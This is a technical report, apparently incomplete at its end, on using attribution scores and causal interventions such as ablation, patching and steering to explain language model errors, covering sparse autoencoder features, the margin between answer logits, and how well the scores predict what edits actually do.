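# Causal interventions and attribution scores in explaining language model errors, and the controls they need

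## What would count as an explanation of a model's error?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A *model error* is a wrong answer, or a wrong token that gets the top score, such as "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. We can count errors from the model's outputs alone, but to find out why one happened, we have to look at the numbers the network computes between prompt and answer. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

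Researchers who study errors this way use two kinds of tool. An *attribution score* estimates how much an internal part of the model contributed to an answer, without changing that part. An *intervention* changes the part during the computation, then lets the rest of the network run. The two can give different results, and either can lead researchers to blame the wrong part. Much of the evidence on when that happens comes from 2026 preprints on open models, whose internal numbers anyone can read and alter.

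Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets a fairly demanding standard for a mechanistic explanation. It should point to particular internal parts, fit them together into a larger computation, predict behaviour on new examples, and be testable by interventions. For the Australian question, explaining the error means identifying the parts that favoured "Sydney" and what activated them, then predicting which other questions the model will get wrong in the same way and how editing those parts would affect the answer.

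### The forward pass as a sum

Language models of this kind are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers (hundreds in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. Every token position has its own.

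A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other token positions. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Zhao writes the step from one layer to the next in simplified form:

$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + A^{(\ell)} + M^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at one token position as it enters layer $\ell$, $A^{(\ell)}$ is what the layer's attention heads add there, and $M^{(\ell)}$ is what its MLP adds. The stream entering the next layer is the sum of these three terms. Real models also rescale the stream before passing it to the attention heads and the MLP, and in many of them the MLP's input includes the attention output, but both outputs are still added to the stream.

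Unrolling the equation shows that the final state of the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers added. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads within an attention layer also add their outputs separately, so it makes sense to ask how much of the final state came from a given head.

But the terms of the sum depend on one another. Layer 6 computes its output from a stream that already contains layer 5's output, so deleting layer 5's output removes that term from the final sum and may also change the terms from all the later layers. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote by writing its negative. If the earlier output were deleted, these heads and neurons would have nothing to cancel, and the net effect could be close to zero even though the deleted term was large.

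### Logits and the margin

At the last position, the model takes the dot product of the final state $r$ with an output direction $o_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products). If we ignore a last rescaling, the result is the token's *logit*, $z_v = o_v^\top r$. The token with the highest logit has the highest probability.

For an error, two logits matter most. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, who studied multiple-choice questions, take the logit of the correct answer and subtract the logit of the strongest wrong one. This difference is the *margin*:

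$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}} = (o_{\text{correct}} - o_{\text{wrong}})^\top r$$

The margin is negative when the model errs, and its size shows how strongly the model favors the wrong answer. At a margin of −2, the wrong answer has about 7.4 times the probability of the correct one ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The margin can register changes that accuracy misses. For example, an edit that takes the margin from −2 to −0.5 weakens the model's preference for the wrong answer but leaves accuracy unchanged. The margin also isolates what we want to explain, which is why the model put "Sydney" above "Canberra". An edit that raises both logits equally doesn't change it.

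It needs a known list of candidate answers, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. Wrong answers in free text remain harder to measure.

### Features

In this report, *component* means any part of a model that a researcher can score or change, such as a layer, an attention head, a single neuron or a direction in the residual stream. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they are a less natural unit than they seem. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*).

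A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the smearing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list $a$ of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

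The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the constant offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ keeps the activations from going below zero. Training penalises both the distance between $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ and the total of the activations in $a$. The second penalty pushes most entries of $a$ to zero, so only a few features are active on any given token.

An *SAE feature* has an activation $a_j$, which changes from token to token, and a fixed decoder direction $d_j$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). This makes features easy to edit. To move a feature from activation $a_j$ to a target $\tau$, Nourbakhsh and colleagues add $(\tau - a_j)\,d_j$ to the residual stream. Setting $\tau = 0$ removes the feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the stream at that point unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

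A model's layers are known from its architecture, but its features have to be inferred. Zhao treats a sparse autoencoder as a proposal about what those features are, because if two real features always occur together in the training data, reconstruction alone cannot distinguish them. The English label on a feature is a further guess.

### Three claims that sound alike

Calling a component "responsible" for an error may mean that the component *predicts* the error, in that it is more active on prompts the model gets wrong. It may mean that the component *contributed* to the wrong logit, in that what it added to the residual stream on this prompt lowered the margin. Or it may mean that *changing* the component changes the answer. None of these claims implies the next.

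For example, suppose a train arrives twelve minutes late, and a passenger misses a connection that would have waited five. Umbrellas on the platform predict late trains because rain both slows trains and brings out umbrellas, but the umbrellas didn't cause the delay. According to the log, a jammed door at an earlier station caused four of the twelve minutes. With a working door, the train would still have been at least eight minutes late, so the passenger would still have missed the connection. A working door might not even have changed the arrival time, because by leaving that station on time the train could have ended up behind a slow freight train and lost the same four minutes at a red signal.

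A change can also prevent an error without acting on its cause. Holding the connecting train for twelve minutes would have let the passenger catch it, though that train had no part in the delay.

A feature that is more active when a model fails may not cause the failure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tests GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, on 300 sentences in which one person hands something to another and the model has to name the recipient. One SAE feature was on average about 56 times as active on the failures as on the successes. A public catalogue labels it as a feature for cryptographic keys, but here it responded to prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed 42 of those 45 prompts. Setting the feature to zero at every position reduced the number of correct answers on them from three to two. A change of one prompt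 is hardly evidence of harm, but if the feature were causing the failures, the number of correct answers should have risen. The result rules out the simplest explanation, that this feature alone causes the failures, but the paper leaves several others open: the feature may be a by-product, it may act together with other features, or the damage may happen in an earlier layer.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that researchers long treated a high attention weight, which records how strongly a head draws on a token, as a sign that the token was important. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly weighted tokens often had little effect.

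Ameisen and colleagues trace how features contribute to one another and to the final logits on a single prompt. To make the contributions add up exactly, they hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original run. A real edit to the model doesn't hold these values fixed, so they treat the resulting graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report general qualitative agreement, which is encouraging, but also some deviations, so each graph still needs to be tested.

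Nourbakhsh and colleagues ask separately whether an intervention shifts the model's preference among answers and whether the shift corrects the error. An intervention that raises the margin from −2 to −0.5 has a real effect, but the model still gives the same wrong answer. A *flip* is any change of answer, and a *repair* is a flip from wrong to correct. An edit that changes one wrong answer to another, such as "Sydney" to "Melbourne", is a flip but not a repair.

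### Intervening

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention" in the precise sense it has in the study of causation, and writes $do(h := \tilde{h})$ for replacing an internal representation $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ while leaving the rest of the computation intact. The model's other operations stay the same, but their outputs can change. A researcher runs the prompt up to a chosen layer, overwrites the residual stream there, and lets every later layer compute from the new value. If a later layer compensates for the change, that compensation is part of the intervention's effect.

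This differs from watching the value of $h$ vary by itself. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level ranking, which puts associations at the bottom, effects of interventions above them, and counterfactuals at the top. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case under an intervention that nobody observed. Evidence from one level doesn't justify claims at a higher one. In their running example, if activations at some layer predict whether a model refuses a request, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If overwriting the layer changes refusals, that shows an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. The same limits apply to explanations of wrong answers.

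Interpretability has one advantage over medicine in that a forward pass is repeatable, so a researcher can rerun the exact prompt that failed with one thing changed. The result applies only to that prompt and that edit, and extending it to other prompts takes more evidence.

### Necessary and sufficient

Interventions can support the conclusion that a component is *necessary* for a behaviour, or that it is *sufficient*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives the usual definitions. A component is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

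For an error, the behaviour is the wrong answer, here "Sydney". To test whether a component is necessary for it, a researcher *ablates* the component, replacing its contribution with zero or some stand-in value, and checks whether the model still answers "Sydney". To test sufficiency, she *patches* the component by recording its activation in the run that failed (the donor) and inserting it into a run that had answered correctly. If the model now answers "Sydney" in that run, the activation was enough to cause the wrong answer there.

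A patch can show sufficiency in that setting, but the rest of the network is still running, so the test never quite matches the "only" in the definition. Zhao makes the related point that *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the stream, can show that the direction is sufficient in a context but bypasses whatever would normally have produced it.

Redundancy is a worse problem for tests of necessity. Suppose two features can each produce "Sydney" without the other. Ablating either one alone leaves the error unchanged, so two careful experiments would miss both causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks and that ablation studies therefore probably miss more causes than researchers expect. Some causes are even harder to find because they only show up once another component has been removed. *Representation in large language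 models* (2025) concludes more generally that unchanged behaviour after an intervention may not mean that the component played no role. The failed ablation of the "keys" feature is therefore weaker evidence against that feature's role in the error than it seems.

Removing features can also mislead when an error requires two of them at once. Removing either one eliminates the error, so two research groups could each claim to have found the cause, when each had found a feature that is necessary but not sufficient.

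### A toy error

The arithmetic of all this is easier to follow on an invented case. Take the Australian question again, with "Canberra" correct and "Sydney" the strongest wrong answer. The margin is −2. Let $u = o_{\text{Canberra}} - o_{\text{Sydney}}$ be the answer-difference direction, with length 1, and leave out the final rescaling, so that moving the final state by 1 along $u$ raises the margin by 1. Two SAE features are active at the last token:

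| Feature | Activation | Length of decoder direction | Dot product of decoder direction with $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B | 10 | 1 | −0.1 |

Both dot products are negative, so both features push the margin towards "Sydney". A's dot product is more negative, and B is more active. Most of each feature's direction is at right angles to $u$. That part doesn't directly affect the margin, though later layers could still use it. Everything else in the stream also contributes to the margin.

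Suppose someone edits A or B and the answer changes. The size of the edit could explain this, because a large enough change to the residual stream may flip an answer whether or not the feature contributed to the error. The result could also depend on which components, layers, token positions and donor examples were changed together, because backup components can make a single ablation understate or overstate a component's role, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) points out.

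## What does an attribution score measure?

Researchers usually compute attribution scores before they intervene, because scoring every component takes much less compute than running an experiment on each one. Each score is the share of the margin attributed to a component. Scoring methods differ in what they compare the actual run with and in how much of the model they treat as linear.

### Direct logit attribution

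The final state $r$ is a sum of what the components wrote at the last position, so the margin is a sum too:

$$m = u^\top r = \sum_c u^\top w_c$$

Here $w_c$ is what component $c$ wrote, and $u$ is again the answer-difference direction. Each term is that component's *direct logit attribution* (DLA). An SAE feature writes its activation times its decoder direction, which gives

$$\text{DLA}_j = a_j\,(d_j^\top u)$$

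Toy feature A gets 4 × (−0.5) = −2.0, and B gets 10 × (−0.1) = −1.0. The margin is −2, so everything else in the stream must add up to +1.0. A ranks above B even though B is two and a half times as active. The calculation takes one forward pass and some dot products.

Removing A would raise the margin by 2, to a tie, if no later component responded to the removal and the final rescaling kept its original value. Unless both conditions hold, the −2.0 is not a reliable prediction of the effect of removing A.

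Later components often do respond. Suppose a later attention head reads A and writes +1.2 towards "Canberra", like the erasing heads that Elhage and colleagues saw hints of. This +1.2 counts towards the head's DLA, not A's. Removing A also removes the head's +1.2, so the margin rises by only 0.8. Conversely, an early feature that writes nothing along $u$ has a DLA of zero, even if A is active only because of it. Components that write only at earlier token positions also have a DLA of zero, because the model computes the logits from the last position's stream. DLA is therefore good at finding the components that wrote the wrong answer at the end, but it often misses where the mistake started.

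The rescaling matters because real models divide the final state by a measure of its size, $s$, before computing logits. The margin is then $u^\top r / s$, and $s$ depends on $r$. Suppose that removing B, a vector of length 10 mostly at right angles to $u$, lowers $s$ from 1 to 0.8. The numerator goes from −2 to −1 and the margin from −2 to −1.25, a rise of 0.75 instead of the 1.0 that DLA suggests. The part of B at right angles to $u$ favoured neither answer, but it increased $s$ and so shrank the contribution of everything else in the stream to the margin.

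### Scores from gradients

A gradient can take the later layers into account. The gradient $\partial m/\partial a_j$ is the rate at which the margin changes when we change feature $j$'s activation slightly and let the rest of the model respond. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this number for every component in a single backward pass. Multiplying it by the activation gives *gradient times activation*:

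$$G_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

If the slope at the current activation holds all the way down to zero, removing the feature changes the margin by $-G_j$. If the feature's direct write is its only route to the answer, and $s$ stays fixed, the gradient is $d_j^\top u$ and the score equals DLA. With the erasing head in place, each unit of A also produces a push of 0.3 towards "Canberra", so the gradient becomes −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. The score becomes −0.8, which matches the effect of removal.

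*Attribution patching* uses the same slope but a different endpoint. It estimates what would happen if we replaced the activation with the one from a donor run:

$$m(a_j \leftarrow a_j^{\text{donor}}) - m \;\approx\; (a_j^{\text{donor}} - a_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

If A's activation is 1 on a similar question that the model answers correctly, and no head interferes, the estimate is (1 − 4) × (−0.5) = +1.5. This estimate uses a different sign convention from the earlier scores because it is the expected change from a patch, while they were contributions to the existing margin.

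Attribution scores estimate the effects of patches because measuring every effect directly can take too many forward passes (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Each component needs its own forward pass, and a 70-billion-parameter model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

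They also found two ways the estimate can miss an important component. The first occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A small change then makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero, even though the donor's activation might be different enough to move the attention elsewhere. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

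The other problem is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component lowers the margin by 10 directly and raises it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of −1. If the linear estimate puts the indirect part at 9.9, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is −0.1 and the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute scores, which takes one more backward pass per layer. Even then, they use the scores as a filter, sorting the components by score and running real patches on the top ones.

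### When two features each suffice

Saturation can occur anywhere in a model, and it shows most clearly how far apart the scores can be. Take a new toy model with two features, whose activations $a$ and $b$ both push towards "Sydney":

$$m = 1 - 3\min(1,\; a + b)$$

With both features off, the margin is 1 and the model answers correctly. The features can lower the margin by at most 3, and either one alone lowers it by that much at activation 1. On our prompt, $a = b = 1$, so the margin is −2.

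Gradient times activation gives each feature a score of 0 because the two features sum to 2, well past the cap, so a small change to either one doesn't change the output.

*Integrated gradients* replace the slope at the current point with the average slope along a path from a chosen baseline $a'$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{a' + t(a - a')}\,dt$$

We raise both features together from zero, so $a = b = t$. The slope for each feature is −3 over the first half of the path, where their sum is below 1, and 0 over the second half. Each feature's score is the average slope, −1.5. The two scores add up to −3, which is the difference between the margin with both features and the margin with neither. This property, called completeness, is the method's main advantage.

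Now compare the scores with what removal does. If we remove one feature, the other still reaches the cap and the margin stays at −2. If we remove both, the margin rises by 3. Gradient times activation is right about removing either feature alone and badly wrong about the pair. Integrated gradients are right about the pair, but anyone who reads −1.5 as the effect of removing one feature will expect a margin of −0.5 and see no change at all. (Gradient times activation was also a bit lucky. If $b$ were 0.5, the slope would still be 0, but removing $a$ would raise the margin by 1.5.)

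Attribution scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the whole path lies past the cap and both features score 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that mostly score a model's inputs, make the same point with the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). The two inputs get half the credit each from a baseline of (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it from (1, 0). Both attributions are correct, because each compares (1, 1) with a different baseline.

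*Shapley values* come from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine switching the components on one at a time in random order, and noting how much the margin changes when each one's turn comes. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the margin when only the components in set $S$ are on, and $n$ components in total,

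$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the saturation example, whichever feature is added first lowers the margin by 3 and the other has no further effect, so each feature's Shapley value, its average over the two orders, is −1.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here, but would give −2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, starting from zero, if the cap applied to $2a + b$ instead. The Shapley values would remain −1.5 each, because either feature alone would still lower the margin by 3.

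Researchers also have to decide whether "off" means zero, an average activation, or the value from a donor run. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for whole models because they require a run for every subset of components, which means about a million forward passes for just twenty components. Researchers can sample random orders instead, which gives estimates that are correct on average but noisy. Integrated gradients need much less compute. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, move the whole input from the donor prompt to the failing prompt in small steps, so that one backward pass per step covers every component. The scores then add up only approximately, because activations inside the model don't change linearly with the input.

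| Score | What it assumes | Approximate cost for $n$ components |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | Later components don't respond, and the final rescaling stays fixed | 1 forward |
| Gradient times activation | The margin is linear between the current activation and zero | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching | The margin is linear between the current activation and the donor's | 2 forward, 1 backward |
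| Integrated gradients, $K$ steps | The baseline and path are the right comparison | $K$ forward, $K$ backward |
| Shapley values, exact | "Off" has a sensible meaning, and every order counts equally | $2^n$ forward |
| Shapley values, $M$ sampled orders | The same, with sampling noise | $M(n+1)$ forward |
| Removing or patching each component for real | Nothing about linearity, but it tests components one at a time | $n$ forward, plus the original run |

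Arora and colleagues also propose learning the scores. Their method keeps the top-scoring $k$ components mostly as they are, mixes donor activations into the others, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. It draws a new $k$ at each training step, so the same scores have to work for both small and large sets of components. They prove that the first update reproduces a form of gradient times activation, and that on average it amounts to a form of integrated gradients. Further training can correct the ranking, because the method keeps testing sets of components in the running model. This takes thousands of training steps in some of their experiments, so the method loses much of the computational advantage that made scores attractive.

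With so many definitions, we should expect scores to disagree, even when each is calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The statement "feature A has the highest attribution" is therefore incomplete without the score used, the baseline and the output being divided among the features.

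### Attribution graphs

All these scores tell us how much a component mattered for the final margin. To explain an error we'd also like to know what activated A in the first place. An *attribution graph* has an edge for each such contribution. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them. If a feature for "Australia" has activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to A, its edge is 3. A's total input is 4, so the other edges into A must account for the remaining 1.

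The edges add up like this only if everything between two features is linear, which isn't the case in a real transformer. Freezing the attention patterns and rescaling factors removes some of the nonlinearity. The MLPs are harder to handle because much of their computation depends on their nonlinearity. Ameisen and colleagues replace them with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder trained to predict the MLPs' outputs from the residual stream. Its features replace the MLPs' neurons, leaving each feature's own threshold as the only nonlinear step. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ is then the sum over all linear paths from source to target, through the residual stream and the frozen heads.

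The transcoder only approximates the MLPs it replaces. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a small 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced, the best version gave the same top token as the original on about half of their test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The corrected model matches the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, although it may compute them by a different mechanism. The corrections appear in the graph as nodes with no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces an error back to one of them can't trace it any further.

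Freezing attention leaves a larger gap. The graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect that the word works mainly by steering attention, which the graph leaves out. This could matter a lot for errors. If a model answers "Sydney" because a head attended to the wrong word, the graph will show what that word contributed but not why the head attended to it.

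The full graphs are also too big to read, with up to millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

### Attribution on real benchmark failures

Most of this work uses short, tidy prompts. The preprint *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether attribution helps with failures in ordinary benchmarks. It uses small open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters for most of the failures and 4 billion for the agent tasks, whose inputs average more than 12,000 tokens.

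For each failed answer, they looked for the earliest token at which the output went wrong. Four large language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked those that at least two models agreed on. They then looked for a contrast token that would correct the model's output if it replaced the wrong token. They kept a case only if the wrong token's logit exceeded the contrast token's by more than 1, which is a margin below −1 in this report's terms.

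That filter removed most of the failures. On the instruction-following and agent benchmarks, about two thirds of the cases dropped out because no contrast token could correct the answer. The study therefore covers errors that depend on one identifiable token, and its findings may reveal little about answers that go wrong gradually. The choice among plausible contrast tokens seems to matter less. In 12 cases where Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs, an average of 7.5 of the top 10 input tokens stayed the same.

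They divided up the logit difference using *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the output and passes shares of it back through the layers by fixed rules. The version they chose, AttnLRP, amounts to gradient times activation with a modified backward pass. This produced a heatmap of the input tokens that pushed towards the wrong answer or the right one. Where the heatmap didn't help, they built a graph of how relevance moved between layers. Two annotators then sorted the cases by whether the heatmap revealed the problem, only the graph did, or neither did.

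The heatmap alone was enough in most cases on three of the four benchmarks. MATH was the exception, with a substantial fraction unexplained even after the graph. The study gives the shares in a chart, but the tables on annotator agreement allow a rough count, because the annotators assigned failure patterns only to explained cases:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Usable for attribution | Explained by heatmap or graph (rough count) |
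|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 12 of 19 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | No count |

These counts date from before the annotators discussed their definitions, and they cover far fewer cases than the usable percentages imply. They are therefore better evidence for the ordering of the benchmarks than for any exact share. In a later analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heatmap alone was enough to explain 34.

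"Explained" here means that annotators saw a plausible reason in a picture. At first, the two annotators agreed on the outcome in 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. Their agreement was a decent 88% on 34 EvalPlus cases, but only after they had discussed what to look for. Outsiders can't easily check the labels because Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the study's code release, includes no prompts or traces.

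The most common pattern in the explained cases was too little weight on a relevant part of the prompt. One prompt asked for a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma anyway, and the word "commas" in the instruction received no relevance against it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word received clear relevance against the comma. Tan and colleagues found this shift across the IFEval failures. They interpret it as a change in how the model uses the instruction, and take it as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But some of the shift is almost automatic. Relevance divides up the logit difference, so when a larger model prefers the right token, relevance has to shift towards that token somewhere, and it is more informative that the shift occurred on the instruction itself.

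The graph helped in a case where the model had repeated a request word for word, as instructed, and should then have produced an opening double angle bracket. Instead, it started again with "First". Both tokens had large scores in the heatmap, so it did little to explain the error. In the graph, the bracket's relevance doubled at layer 16 and briefly exceeded that of "First", but "First" then had several large contributions in layers 18 to 23 and finished 5.25 logits higher. The graph therefore shows where the wrong token gained its lead, but not why it did so in those layers.

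Tan and colleagues also masked the top-scoring input tokens in 60 failures. Masking 1.7 tokens on average was enough to make the model switch from its wrong token to another, though not necessarily to the correct one.

The MATH failures probably resisted explanation because the graphs were too coarse. Each node represents an entire hidden state, and its score sums the relevance of all the vector's entries. If one group of entries pushes the wrong digit up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5, the node scores 0. In one failure, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and for the next digit it ranked 0 above the correct digit, 1. A heatmap can show that the model used the right numbers, but the mistake is in the arithmetic, which may involve individual neurons. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing those neurons in future work, so it is still unknown whether finer graphs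 would explain these errors.

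## How well do attribution scores predict what an intervention does?

Researchers can test an attribution score by scoring every component, intervening on each one, and comparing the predicted effects with the measured ones. Several 2026 preprints report such tests, with results ranging from near-perfect agreement to a weak negative correlation. A score predicts how one particular change would affect one particular output. Much of the range in results arises because some of the studies with poor agreement measured the effect of a different change or the effect on a different output.

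### Small steps and large ones

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied four open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Each model had a sparse autoencoder at one layer. The output they tracked was $F(h)$, the log-probability of the answer given the residual stream $h$. For an edit that adds a vector $\Delta(h)$ to the stream, their score is

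$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. This is the linear estimate behind gradient times activation and attribution patching, written for any edit. If the edit ablates a feature, for example, $\Delta(h)$ is minus the feature's activation times its decoder direction.

They first steered each feature by only a quarter of a standard deviation of its natural variation. The score had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was 1.00 on every model. But these steps changed the probability of the answer by a median of less than 0.1%, and a gradient almost has to predict the effect of such a small change correctly. The result confirms that the calculation works, but we learn little from it about edits large enough to correct an error.

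For larger edits, they added one or five times the highest activation that each feature reached on the test prompts. They did this for two groups of features, one that had passed a statistical test of importance and one whose activations had the steepest relationship with the answer's log-probability. The ranges run across the four models:

| Steering step | Features chosen by | Measured effect differs from the score by more than half | Top answer token changes |
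|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum activation | Importance test | 4–24% of cases | 5–22% of runs |
| 1 × maximum activation | Steepest slope | 7–15% | 2–7% |
| 5 × maximum activation | Importance test | 65–74% | 30–68% |
| 5 × maximum activation | Steepest slope | 39–60% | 15–34% |

At a steering strength of one maximum activation, the score still predicts the effect fairly well, with the right sign in at least 93% of cases on every model. At five times that strength, answers flip often, but the score is wrong by a wide margin for most features in the first group and roughly half in the second. This is a problem for studying errors, because the edits that change answers most often are the ones the score predicts worst. The table may also slightly overstate the score's accuracy, because Guo and colleagues steered each feature in both directions and combined the results, which cancels part of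 the curvature that a one-way edit would show.

Ablation removes only the activation already present, so it tends to be a smaller edit than steering at five times the maximum activation. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases.

### Why correlation with the answer is a poor substitute

Researchers often choose which features to steer or ablate without computing any gradient. They look for features whose activations go up and down with the model's answers across many prompts. Guo and colleagues call this evidence a discovery score.

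In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the importance test ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation moved the residual stream four times as far. One backward pass was enough to predict both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their aggregate results, so it only illustrates the problem.

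To compare discovery scores with interventions in the same units, they fitted a straight line from each feature's activity at the last token to the log-probability of the answer. Multiplying the slope by the average edit gives $\rho$, the change we would expect if the correlation were causal. The steepest slopes were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of small-step steering. The slope also had the opposite sign to the gradient score in 22 of the 80 cases where both clearly differed from zero.

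The gap between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The term $s$, called the Stein residual, is the difference between a slope fitted across prompts and the model's slope on each prompt. Suppose a feature's activation is near 0 on half the prompts and near 10 on the rest, and the log-probability rises only between 4 and 6. The fitted line slopes clearly upward, but a small edit to the activation doesn't change the log-probability on any of the prompts.

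The term $c$ covers omitted variables. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but only the first affects the answer. A line fitted to the second has an equally steep slope, yet editing the second changes nothing because the first keeps its activation. The term also includes the effects of edits at positions left out of the line. On GPT-2 and both Gemma models, about a third of the features from the importance test had a non-negligible predicted ablation effect, while the fitted line implied almost none. Nearly all of these features were never active at the last token.

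The term $e$ arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. For example, suppose a feature has activation 4 on half the prompts, where each unit adds 1 to the log-probability, and activation 0 on the others, where the model is insensitive to it. Ablation removes 2 units on average and the average slope is 0.5, so multiplying these averages gives a drop of 1. The actual average drop is 2, because the feature is active only on the prompts where the model is sensitive to it. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so $e$ is zero.

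In the steering experiments, $s$ and $c$ were both large, with medians between about 40% and 90% of the slope. More careful line-fitting would not obviously remove either.

More data of the same kind may not help either. Guo and colleagues prove that two models can give identical outputs on every observed prompt and still respond differently to an edit that moves the stream in a direction in which the observed activations never vary. In their experiments, about 99.9% of the typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. But they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and eleven points can vary in at most ten of the many thousands of available dimensions, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The general argument doesn't depend on it, and gradients avoid the problem because they come from the model itself.

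### Scores built for a different replacement

Every ablation or patch replaces the original value with another, and a score has to assume the same replacement to predict the effect. The cleanest measurement of how much this matters comes from *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which used flyvis, a neural network that estimates motion from video and whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. The network has only 604 classes of connection between cell types, so Dhawan could intervene on every class rather than a sample. He did this in ten trained versions of the network, for two responses to moving patterns.

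The main intervention replaced the current through a connection with its average over other video clips. Dhawan scored the connections with a version of attribution patching, once as if the intervention deleted the current and once for the replacement he actually used. He compared each set of scores with the measured effects using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.13 for the deletion scores and 0.87 for the replacement scores.

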